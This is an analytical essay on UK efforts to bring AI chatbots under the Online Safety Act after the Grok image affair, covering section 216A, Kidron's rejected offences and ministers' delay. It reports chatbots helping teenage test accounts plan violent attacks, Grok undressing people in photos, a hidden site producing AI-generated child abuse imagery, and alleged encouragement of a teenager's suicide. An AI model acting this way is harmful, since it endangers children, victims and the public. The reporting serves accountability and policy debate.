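Evidence of criminal images on a different chatbot service emerged well before the Grok affair. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) describes 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM on one site between 1 June and 7 August 2025. Most showed children who appeared to be 11 to 13. Ordinary visitors saw what looked like legal chatbots for adults, but people who followed a particular link found characters that simulated the sexual abuse of children, with criminal images alongside them. The site also offered to generate more images, but the foundation's analysts had no legal authority to test that.

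This is good evidence that other chatbot services can involve material at least as serious as Grok's, but weaker evidence of a gap in the law. Users had made some of the site's chatbots, so on Ofcom's reading of the Act, the illegal content duties probably already applied to the site if it had a sufficient link with the UK.

The Internet Watch Foundation received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193 the year before (*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). The 17 reports from this site would be only about 3 per cent of that total. Mainstream chatbots seem to play a more indirect part. The foundation's analysts found offenders asking them for technical help with open-source image tools while hiding what it was for.

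One test did find a failing that most of the industry shared. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots to help plan violent attacks. Eight were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to discourage the user.

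IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the researchers collected more than 700 responses, and that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in virtually every interaction. The scenarios included school shootings and knife attacks. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that DeepSeek ended a conversation about long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

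This test supports a general rule better than anything Grok did, because so many companies failed it. But the results came out on 11 March 2026, after Starmer's announcement, and Grok was not among the ten chatbots tested. The test accounts were set in the United States and Ireland, so the results may differ in Britain. It is also unclear how much of the advice would count as illegal content, since helping somebody plan a murder can be a crime but giving general information about rifles usually is not.

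Grok was the worst of the mainstream chatbots that reporters compared for undressing people in images, but other chatbots have different faults. A filter that blocks those images would not stop a chatbot from giving advice on knife attacks.

### How many people use chatbots

Starmer launched his plan at an event about children, and Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) shows that many children were using chatbots by the autumn. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article from the Irish online safety group Children of the Digital Age. Among children who use the internet, 81 per cent had used a chatbot in the previous six months.

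Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same 81 per cent but applies it to ages 11 to 17, so the two accounts differ on whether it includes younger children. The figure for adults was 64 per cent. More than a third of the children who used chatbots did so every day, which would be about 28 per cent of all online children surveyed. About 53 per cent of child users did schoolwork with them, and 9 per cent used them for company or to have someone to talk to.

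These figures measure use, and the survey could not show whether chatbots had harmed anybody. They still matter because a fault in a popular chatbot could affect a large share of British children. But a badly designed rule could affect just as many, and most of them seem to use chatbots for homework or hobbies.

### Whether pressure was enough

Starmer won his concession from a service that the law already covered, which is the biggest difficulty for his argument. The episode shows what ministers and a regulator could achieve with a law behind them, but little about what they could do to a chatbot outside the Act.

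Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, has also used X as an example of the existing law working. At an October hearing, transcribed in the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), he told MPs that the aim was "genuinely changing behaviours" and named X among the good early examples. He may not have meant only Grok, since X had also fixed its age checks and made promises about hate and terrorist content.

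But the law had not prevented the craze. In May 2025, an investigative report revealed that Grok was undressing people in public replies, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*. The publicity led to a fix, and Grok began to answer similar requests with "I can't help with that." The fix lasted only about half a year. At the end of 2025, X added a button that let users edit any photograph with AI, and the bikini trend followed.

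This supports the claim that public pressure is unreliable. It also suggests that a rule alone is not enough, because the illegal content duties already applied to X. If X failed to assess the risk of its new button properly, which Ofcom has yet to decide, the remedy might be to enforce existing British law faster. Extending the same duties to hundreds more companies could slow enforcement unless Ofcom got more staff.

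The strongest evidence for a wider rule in the Grok case is that the Grok account on X, where Ofcom could demand answers and seek a block, changed much more than standalone Grok, where Ofcom could not investigate illegal images. This isn't conclusive, because the public was also angriest about the pictures on X, so the company had more reason to deal with those regardless of the law.

Starmer's claim to have won against Grok in January also weakens the case for the rule he announced in February. If a prime minister can make a company fix its chatbot in a few days by threatening it, Parliament hardly needs to pass a new law.

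He could answer that threats need legal backing, which the threat to block X had. Ministers could threaten new legislation against a chatbot the Act doesn't cover, but passing it would take time and the company might not believe them.

Publicity also depends on somebody seeing the problem. Grok caused an outcry because it posted its pictures publicly. WIRED found people misusing Gemini because they discussed it on Reddit. If those users had kept quiet, there would have been nothing to report and no company for Starmer to threaten. A duty to assess risks would make a company look for such misuse before a journalist found it, and would give Ofcom a reason to ask what the company had found.

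### The cost to careful and small providers

City AM's *Starmer closes chatbot loophole in Online Safety Act* lists ChatGPT and Gemini alongside xAI as targets of the plan, though both did much better than Grok in the Reuters test. The government's phrase "all AI chatbot providers" would also cover a small company whose chatbot answers questions about train tickets.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* explains how broad rules can go wrong. The paper, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, discusses bills in the United States. ITIF complains that lawmakers use "chatbot" as a catch-all. A bill meant to stop people becoming attached to AI companions may also cover customer service bots, which few people are likely to become attached to. ITIF also considers a general "duty of care" towards children too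 vague. Companies afraid of being sued may remove useful information about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, for adults as well as children.

ITIF accepts that children's suicides and other recent cases show a clear need for effective rules, and it praises a revised American bill that puts chatbots into tiers. It favours parental controls and a setting on children's devices that tells apps the user is underage, rather than making everyone prove their age.

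The complaint about vagueness applies less to Starmer's February proposal, which covered illegal content, a narrower category than "harm". A provider may still struggle to judge whether a chatbot's answer is illegal. The existing duties require proportionate measures. If Parliament kept that principle, the train company would have to write a short risk assessment for a bot that can't make pictures, and probably do little else. ChatGPT's provider would have more to do, but it already has many of the filters. Meta told Reuters that its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate images, so a duty to refuse them should require little extra work from it.

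Exempting small providers altogether would be a mistake. The site where the Internet Watch Foundation found 17 reports of CSAM was not a famous chatbot, and many nudification tools come from obscure companies. It would make more sense to exempt chatbots that cannot make images or hold open-ended conversations, because that exemption would depend on what the product can do.

A rule that covers private conversations also raises a free-speech objection. A company could comply by blocking certain outputs, but it might instead read and store more of what its users write, or refuse anything that sounds sexual. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for free expression online, told WIRED that "abusively sexualised images" were one of the core risks of image generators, according to Mwende. She also urged people to look at how others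 use these tools, which suggests targeting the abuse without restricting lawful uses. But she made these comments in December 2025, before Starmer announced his plan.

### Harms that a rule on illegal content would miss

Some of the most serious worries about chatbots have little to do with illegal pictures. In November 2026, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on AI companions. Children of the Digital Age explains one risk the paper considers, which is that harm can build up over a long series of conversations. A child might ask a chatbot to settle every quarrel with her friends, and gradually stop talking to them. Each reply could be polite, sensible and legal. Researchers do not yet know how often this happens or what effects it has.

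The illegal content duties are poorly suited to this problem because they require a company to look for particular material that amounts to a crime. Testing a chatbot with one bad request at a time would also miss it.

The death of Adam Raine falls somewhere in between. Booth reports that Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, took his own life after what his family allege were "months of encouragement from ChatGPT". Intentionally encouraging someone's suicide is a crime in England, so the duties might cover the worst messages in a case like this. But a company could argue that its chatbot had no intent. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls without waiting for a British rule.

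Parents who heard Starmer promise to deal with "all AI bots" could reasonably have expected more than the rule would deliver, though that is no reason to leave illegal content alone. The government responded by consulting separately on restricting children's use of chatbots.

### How campaigners and the opposition reacted

Several groups that responded on the day wanted the government to go further or move faster. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan. According to the UK Government, the charity's chief executive, Chris Sherwood, wanted platforms and AI tools "to stop harmful content at the source" and thought such measures would protect children better than banning them from social media. In September 2025, he had asked for something broader, a legal duty of care to children for all AI developers.

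Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, called the announcement a "welcome downpayment" and asked for a new Online Safety Act. He looked forward to action against "high-risk AI Chatbots", a narrower target than all chatbots. *No platform gets a free pass*, from the online safety charity SWGfL, also supported closing the loophole but warned that a blanket ban on social media would create an illusion of safety.

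Munira Wilson, for the Liberal Democrats, accused the government of "kicking the can down the road" and asked for a firm timetable, according to PYMNTS's *British Government Vows Changes to Toughen Children’s Online Safety Laws* (2026). Her criticism was fair, because the government's promised amendment would not itself bind any chatbot company.

### Whether Grok was the reason or the occasion

The government was already working on related laws before January 2026. By September 2025, the Crime and Policing Bill was due to create an offence covering AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation was also pressing ministers for the wider AI safety regulation they had promised. In November, a minister told the Commons that the government was reviewing how the Online Safety Act applied to chatbots. In December, the government committed to banning nudification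 apps as part of its strategy on violence against women and girls.

The November review was the closest of these to Starmer's plan, but a review does not commit the government to a new law. After Grok, the government promised to make every provider comply. Booth describes ministers as "emboldened" by X's change. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) instead says that the government acted after "increasing pressure" over online safety and the misuse of AI. Both explanations may be true, since a government whose critics call it slow has good reason to announce something after a popular success.

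The Grok case therefore looks more like the trigger for the rule than the original reason for it. It probably led the government to move from reviewing the issue to promising a rule, and to announce it sooner. This helps the government's case in one respect, because the argument for regulating other chatbots does not depend on Grok being typical.

But the Grok case may also have shaped what the government promised. A duty to prevent illegal content fits the pictures Grok made much better than it fits the cases behind Ofcom's 2024 letter, which involved a teenager's relationship with a chatbot and imitations of two dead girls.

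## The power Parliament passed and what ministers have done with it

On 2 March 2026, two weeks after Starmer's visit to Putney, the government tabled the chatbot amendment it had promised. The ministers who explained it sounded much less combative than he had. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, wrote that work with Ofcom had revealed "an uneven application to generative AI services" in the Online Safety Act. A new clause in the Crime and Policing Bill would let the secretary of state extend the Act to the services it did not cover. Their letter did not mention Grok or X.

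The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on 29 April, and the clause took effect the same day. It lets ministers impose duties on chatbot companies by making regulations, but it imposes no duties itself. By early December there was no public sign that ministers had drafted any regulations.

### What the power covers

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the secretary of state "amend any provision" of the Online Safety Act by regulations, for two purposes. One is to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content. The other is to reduce the risk of harm from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, the serious crimes listed in that Act's schedules.

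An "AI service" is any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, or has a part that can, however little of its content comes from AI. In "illegal AI-generated content", "illegal" means nearly the same as in the rest of the Online Safety Act, where illegal content is content that amounts to one of certain crimes. The section does not use the word "chatbot" or define "AI" beyond saying it is "short for artificial intelligence", and it leaves ministers to define "AI-generated" in the regulations.

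These definitions cover ChatGPT, standalone Grok and X, as well as search engines that write summaries and train companies' customer service bots. Ministers can narrow the scope by exempting some kinds of service or setting thresholds a service must meet before the duties apply.

Read literally, the February promise left out any chatbot already in scope because it searches the web. Section 216A is broad enough to cover those chatbots too. But the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which the Home Office and two other departments published to justify the power, still describes the aim as bringing in "currently unregulated" services. Ministers could therefore use the power without closing this part of the gap.

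The second purpose matters for pictures that nobody shares. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that the offences of creating and requesting a fake intimate image are to become priority offences. Regulations could then require a chatbot company to reduce the risk that people use its product to commit these offences, without anyone having to decide whether an unshared picture counts as illegal content.

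Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the regulations can include:

- the illegal content duties that now apply to user-to-user and search services, or similar ones, including those on handling users' reports and complaints
- duties to deal with fraudulent advertisements, whether or not AI made them
- a requirement to report child sexual exploitation and abuse
- fees, which regulated companies pay to fund Ofcom's work
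- powers for Ofcom to demand information from chatbot companies, investigate them and fine them.

Chatbot companies could face stricter rules than X does in one respect. Some duties on social networks apply only to the most serious kinds of illegal content, but ministers may extend the equivalent duties on AI services to all illegal AI-generated content. They may also rewrite the part of the Online Safety Act on content made by bots. That would let them settle whose intention counts when a chatbot threatens somebody unprompted, which the Act leaves unclear.

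The power has few limits. The regulations must serve one of the two purposes. They cannot change the Online Safety Act's definition of "harm", and they can bind a foreign company only if its service has the same kind of link with the UK that the Act already requires for social networks.

Section 216A does not require the secretary of state to consult anyone. Parliament could have added such a duty, as it did in section 245 of the same Act, which requires ministers to consult the devolved governments before using an unrelated power over police data. The memorandum promises "a period of consultation", but ministers could drop that more easily than a statutory duty.

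Regulations under the section need the "affirmative procedure", in which the secretary of state lays a draft before Parliament and both the Commons and the Lords must approve it before it can become law. Neither House can change the text. There is no deadline for making regulations, but section 249 requires ministers to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations first.

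### The rival plan to make unsafe chatbots a crime

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, wanted Parliament to act on chatbots directly. She proposed a set of criminal offences for the companies and people who supply them. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) gives the text of one of these amendments, number 422D, which would have created three offences:

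1. creating or supplying a chatbot that produces certain dangerous content, such as tactics or targets for terrorism or other violence
2. creating or supplying a chatbot without assessing the risk that it will produce such content
3. finding such a risk and failing to take steps to reduce it before releasing the chatbot to the public.

The maximum sentence was five years in prison. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported the amendments, said they would also outlaw coercive design and make senior technology executives personally liable, according to Parallel Parliament.

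The second and third offences resemble the duties that X already has, with prison as a possible penalty. The first goes much further. Its text does not mention intent or how often a chatbot must produce the content. On a literal reading, a company could assess every risk, fix the ones it found and still commit a crime if a user tricked its chatbot into one bad answer. The content covered includes anything that "encourages activity which threatens public safety", which is vague enough to worry even careful companies. Kidron accepted that the drafting needed work and offered to improve it with both sides of the House.

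*Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), by the law firm RPC, explains that the offences depended on the user's age. For adults, they covered content promoting terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For under-18s, they also covered pornography and material encouraging suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or bullying, much of which is legal.

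Kidron's plan therefore covered harms outside the scope of the government's power. But if RPC's summary is complete, the plan would have missed most of the Grok affair, because it would not have covered an adult asking for a sexualised picture of another adult. The House of Commons Library (2026) describes the offences more broadly, as covering chatbots that can make "illegal content". Kidron's examples were about children and violence. She told peers about Sewell Setzer, an American boy who killed himself after, she said, a chatbot had coerced and encouraged him. She also read out a Reddit post in which a parent wrote that Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, had interrupted a child's story to ask what she was wearing. Nobody had verified the post, but even if it was accurate, it is hard to say what crime it describes.

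She attacked the government's clause for leaving all this out. It dealt only with illegal harm, did not define a chatbot and gave parents no recourse, since Ofcom has no duty to take up individual complaints. Officials had told her the wording was deliberately broad and that they meant to narrow it later, but they could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

Some of her points about enforcement were weaker. She said the clause didn't cover enforcement, but it lets ministers give Ofcom its full range of powers over AI services, including fines. She also said the Online Safety Act's civil penalties had so far amounted to one fine of £55,000, but Ofcom had issued six fines by mid-January, including one of £1 million. Her broader complaint, that a slow regulator was about to get more work, is harder to answer. At that point Ofcom had been investigating X for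 more than two months, and by December it still hadn't reached even a provisional decision.

### The votes, and which plan survived

On 18 March the Lords agreed to Kidron's offences and, later that day, voted by 83 to 64 to add the government's power, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Those in favour were 81 Labour peers and two who belong to no party group. Every Conservative, Liberal Democrat and crossbencher who voted, including Kidron, opposed the government's power.

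Only 147 peers voted on the government's chatbot power. Earlier in the same sitting, 419 had voted on an amendment about glorifying terrorism, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026). A week later, a Conservative speaker complained that the government had held the chatbot vote "outrageously late", and the turnout supports that complaint.

The bill then returned to the Commons with 532 amendments from the Lords, on subjects from non-crime hate incidents to abortion. MPs had never debated the chatbot power, because the government had introduced it after the Commons had finished its detailed work on the bill. They kept the power and rejected Kidron's offences. The government instead offered the progress report that became section 249.

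Kidron called this "process not action" when the bill came back to the Lords on 16 April. Lord Hanson replied for the government that ministers shared her aim but disagreed with her about "the most effective and enforceable way" to achieve it, according to Parallel Parliament. She asked peers to insist on the offences, and they refused by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament. She would have won if four peers had switched sides, though the Commons could have rejected the offences again.

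Lawyers have since given conflicting accounts of the result. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act created a criminal offence of developing or supplying a chatbot that generates prohibited content. RPC, writing on 11 June, treated the offences as a proposal still on its way to the Commons. Osborne Clarke had written a week earlier that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

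Osborne Clarke is right. The Lords gave up the offences on 16 April, and the Act contains the report that the government offered instead. Clyde & Co may have worked from the version of the bill that left the Lords in March, which included the offences. A chatbot company that relied on Clyde & Co's account would wrongly think its staff already risked prison for a bad answer.

The Act did create some narrower crimes that could apply to a few chatbots. Osborne Clarke explains that one new offence covers making or supplying a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, and another covers making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images. The second is aimed at "nudification" tools. These offences could cover a companion app built for either purpose, but a general chatbot that people misuse is a harder case. Under section 250, a company also commits an offence if one of its senior managers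 commits it while acting within the scope of their job. Kidron's plan would have done the reverse, making executives answer for what their company's product did.

The Act's new rules on intimate images are stricter for X than for any private chatbot. User-to-user and search services will have to deal with an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and disobeying a final Ofcom decision that requires this is a crime. A chatbot that falls outside the Online Safety Act has no such duty, even if it made the image.

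### The argument over ministers' powers

Lawyers call a power to change an Act of Parliament by regulations a "Henry VIII power", after the king who ruled partly by proclamation. The government accepted that section 216A is one and defended it mainly on grounds of speed. The memorandum argues that chatbots are changing quickly, that they need their own duties because they work differently from social networks, and that ministers would not know which duties work until they had consulted. The power would let ministers act as soon as they had the evidence, "rather than waiting for another suitable bill".

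The government also argued that the power was "appropriately constrained and predictable", because the duties would resemble those already in the Online Safety Act. Parliament had debated those duties at length before passing the Act, so in principle it was only letting ministers apply them to one more kind of company.

England and Fox (2026) disagree in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*. They work for the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. Their objection rests on the word "includes" in Section 216A, which makes its list of what the regulations may contain a set of examples rather than a limit. In their view, ministers could also use the power to create criminal offences, charge new fees or give themselves further powers. They cite Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who noted that new offences could apply to people who possess or share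 AI tools as well as to the companies. If they are right, the government persuaded Parliament to reject Kidron's offences while taking a power that would let ministers create their own with less debate.

Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University who advises a network of online safety campaigners, told Tech Policy Press that the power amounted to introducing "a third of the Online Safety Act" by regulations (*UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*).

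Each House will vote on the regulations, and Hanson reminded peers on 18 March that they could reject them. Some critics exaggerated how little control Parliament would have. The Conservative who complained about the late vote called the clause "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and said that "parliamentarians will have no say", according to Parallel Parliament. The vote does give members only limited control, because they must accept or reject a draft as a whole, even if they object to only a small part of it, and Parliament very rarely rejects regulations. A crossbench peer added that ministers frequently bring regulations to the House without an impact assessment or a useful explanation, including some under the Online Safety Act itself (Parallel Parliament).

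England and Fox also point out that the government had broken its own guidance. Under that guidance, departments should put significant changes into Acts and should avoid taking a power merely because they have not had time to work out a policy. The government comes close to admitting that it did this in the memorandum, which explains that the details could not go in the bill because the evidence was not yet available.

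England and Fox argue that Parliament can pass a short bill on one subject within weeks, or even days if it has to, so the government could have consulted first and then introduced one. Events so far support their argument. Ministers have held the power for more than seven months without publishing a draft, which is long enough to have passed such a bill. This shows that the delay wasn't caused by the time Parliament takes. It doesn't prove that a bill would have been quicker, because ministers would still have needed to consult and decide what to put in it.

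Regulations are also easier to challenge in court than an Act of Parliament, because judges cannot strike down an Act but can strike down regulations that go beyond the power Parliament gave or breach human rights. Three technology companies took Ofcom to court in 2026 over requests for data. If a rule for all chatbots restricted lawful speech or forced companies to read private conversations, a technology company would probably challenge it.

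England and Fox would keep such powers but suggest letting MPs attach conditions to their approval. MPs could then tell ministers what to change in a draft without rewriting it themselves. With chatbots, MPs might accept the duties on image generation and send back a definition that covered the train company.

The best argument for the power is that the technology is changing fast. An Act drafted in March 2026 around chatbots that answer questions might fit badly with AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. But Parliament could have met this need with a narrower clause that wrote chatbots' basic illegal content duties into the Act and left ministers to decide the exemptions and technical definitions. Kidron asked for something similar just before the vote on her amendments, when she invited the government to come back with a measure "narrow and to the point".

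### The separate rules on children's access

On the same day as the Crime and Policing Act, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gave ministers a second power that affects chatbots. They can require online services to keep children out or to restrict particular features for children. The ban on under-16s using social media that Starmer confirmed in June is based on this power.

The two powers are easy to confuse because the second can also apply to chatbots. The consultation that closed on 26 May asked about minimum ages and time limits for children who use chatbots. When the ban was about to be announced, *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the restrictions were expected to cover them. The government plans to introduce the children's rules in spring 2027 and has published a guide for families, DCMS's *Fact sheet*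 (2026).

Those rules will govern which services and features a child can use, but they will not stop a chatbot from making an illegal picture for an adult.

| | AI chatbot power | Children's access power | Kidron's offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 | Removed from the bill in April 2026 |
| What it deals with | Illegal AI-generated content and priority offences, for users of all ages | Children's use of services and features | Dangerous content, with a longer list for under-18s |
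| Must ministers use it? | No | Yes | Would have needed no regulations |
| Deadline | Progress report by 31 December 2026 | Regulations before Parliament by the end of April 2027 | None |
| Who would enforce it | Ofcom, if the regulations provide for it | Ministers decide in the regulations | Police and criminal courts |

The difference between "may" and "must" probably helps explain why the children's rules have moved faster. According to Osborne Clarke, the children's Act required ministers to report on progress within three months, with a timeline, and to lay regulations within twelve. Ministers only have to report once on the chatbot power, and they don't have to give any dates. Politics mattered too. In the government's early analysis of its consultation, which had received 70,000 responses, 89 per cent of parents and carers supported a legal minimum age for social media. There was no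 comparable campaign to extend the illegal content duties to standalone chatbots.

### A new prime minister and a new department

Starmer left office without using the power. Andy Burnham replaced him as Labour leader on 17 July and as prime minister on 20 July, less than twelve weeks after the Act passed (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*).

That was not the case for chatbots. Westminster Brief reports that at the start of July, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson in the Commons said the change of leader was "putting any major announcements on hold" and asked for a guarantee that one on AI and online safety would still come that month. England and Fox had warned in March that the power would pass to future ministers whose priorities nobody could know. They may have had a different party in mind, but a change of leader within Labour was enough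 to give the power to a government that had never promised to use it.

Burnham's government has also moved responsibility for online safety, which belonged to Kendall's technology department under Starmer. Government pages now list it mainly under the culture department, which has returned to an older name, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The move did not affect the power, because section 216A gives it to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any Secretary of State.

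The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Commons on 8 September that the new government would be "acting more quickly and more decisively from now on". According to Hansard, the official record, she promised a new Act to make large technology companies build protections into phones and tablets, so that children could not take, share or view nude images. Apps that children use would also have to block nudity. Her opening statement did not mention chatbots, Grok or the power in section 216A.

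Her account of this decision bears on Starmer's claim about threats. In June the government had given technology companies three months to produce plans for protecting children on their devices. Apple and Google made what she called "significant commitments", but she decided that these did not match the scale of the problem and said the government would legislate. She added that it would reconsider the need for a law if the companies solved the problem first. As with Grok, ministers had pressed large companies into making changes, though this time without a public row, and the changes fell short of what ministers wanted.

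Her announcement also weakens the case for taking the chatbot power. The government had said it needed the power to avoid waiting for another suitable bill. Within five months of getting it, ministers were promising a bill on children's safety online, to which they could have added duties on chatbots.

In October the government sought a different power over AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that ministers added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The government is therefore still interested in regulating AI, but this clause is part of a cyber security bill and would not extend the illegal content duties to chatbots.

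### Where the promise stands in December 2026

By getting the power through Parliament in April, the government kept the narrow version of its promise, the one in the notes to its February press release.

The government has not kept the promise in the main text, to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties". In June, five weeks after the Act passed, the online safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the Online Safety Act required "some AI chatbots" to protect their users from illegal content, as quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). That was still true in early December. No draft regulations under section 216A appear to have reached Parliament, and ministers do not seem to have opened the consultation the memorandum said would come first. The spring consultation was about children's use of technology, so it does not replace this one.

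It is therefore still unclear what the regulations would require. If they copied the existing duties, the company behind standalone Grok would have to assess and reduce the risk that people use it to make CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. The company would also have to keep records that Ofcom could demand to see. Ofcom could investigate the company over such images and fine it for failing in these duties. None of this would apply to pictures that Grok made before the regulations came into force.

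The duties would also take time to start. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the illegal content duties began about 17 months later, in March 2025, after Ofcom had written the codes and guidance. If Parliament approved chatbot regulations in March 2027 and Ofcom took equally long, the duties would begin in August 2028, two and a half years after Starmer's remark. Ofcom could probably move faster by adapting its existing codes, but it cannot do that until the regulations are written.

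The next deadline is 31 December 2026, when the progress report is due. Ministers could meet it by reporting that they have made no progress, because section 249 does not require them to explain a delay or set a date for the regulations.
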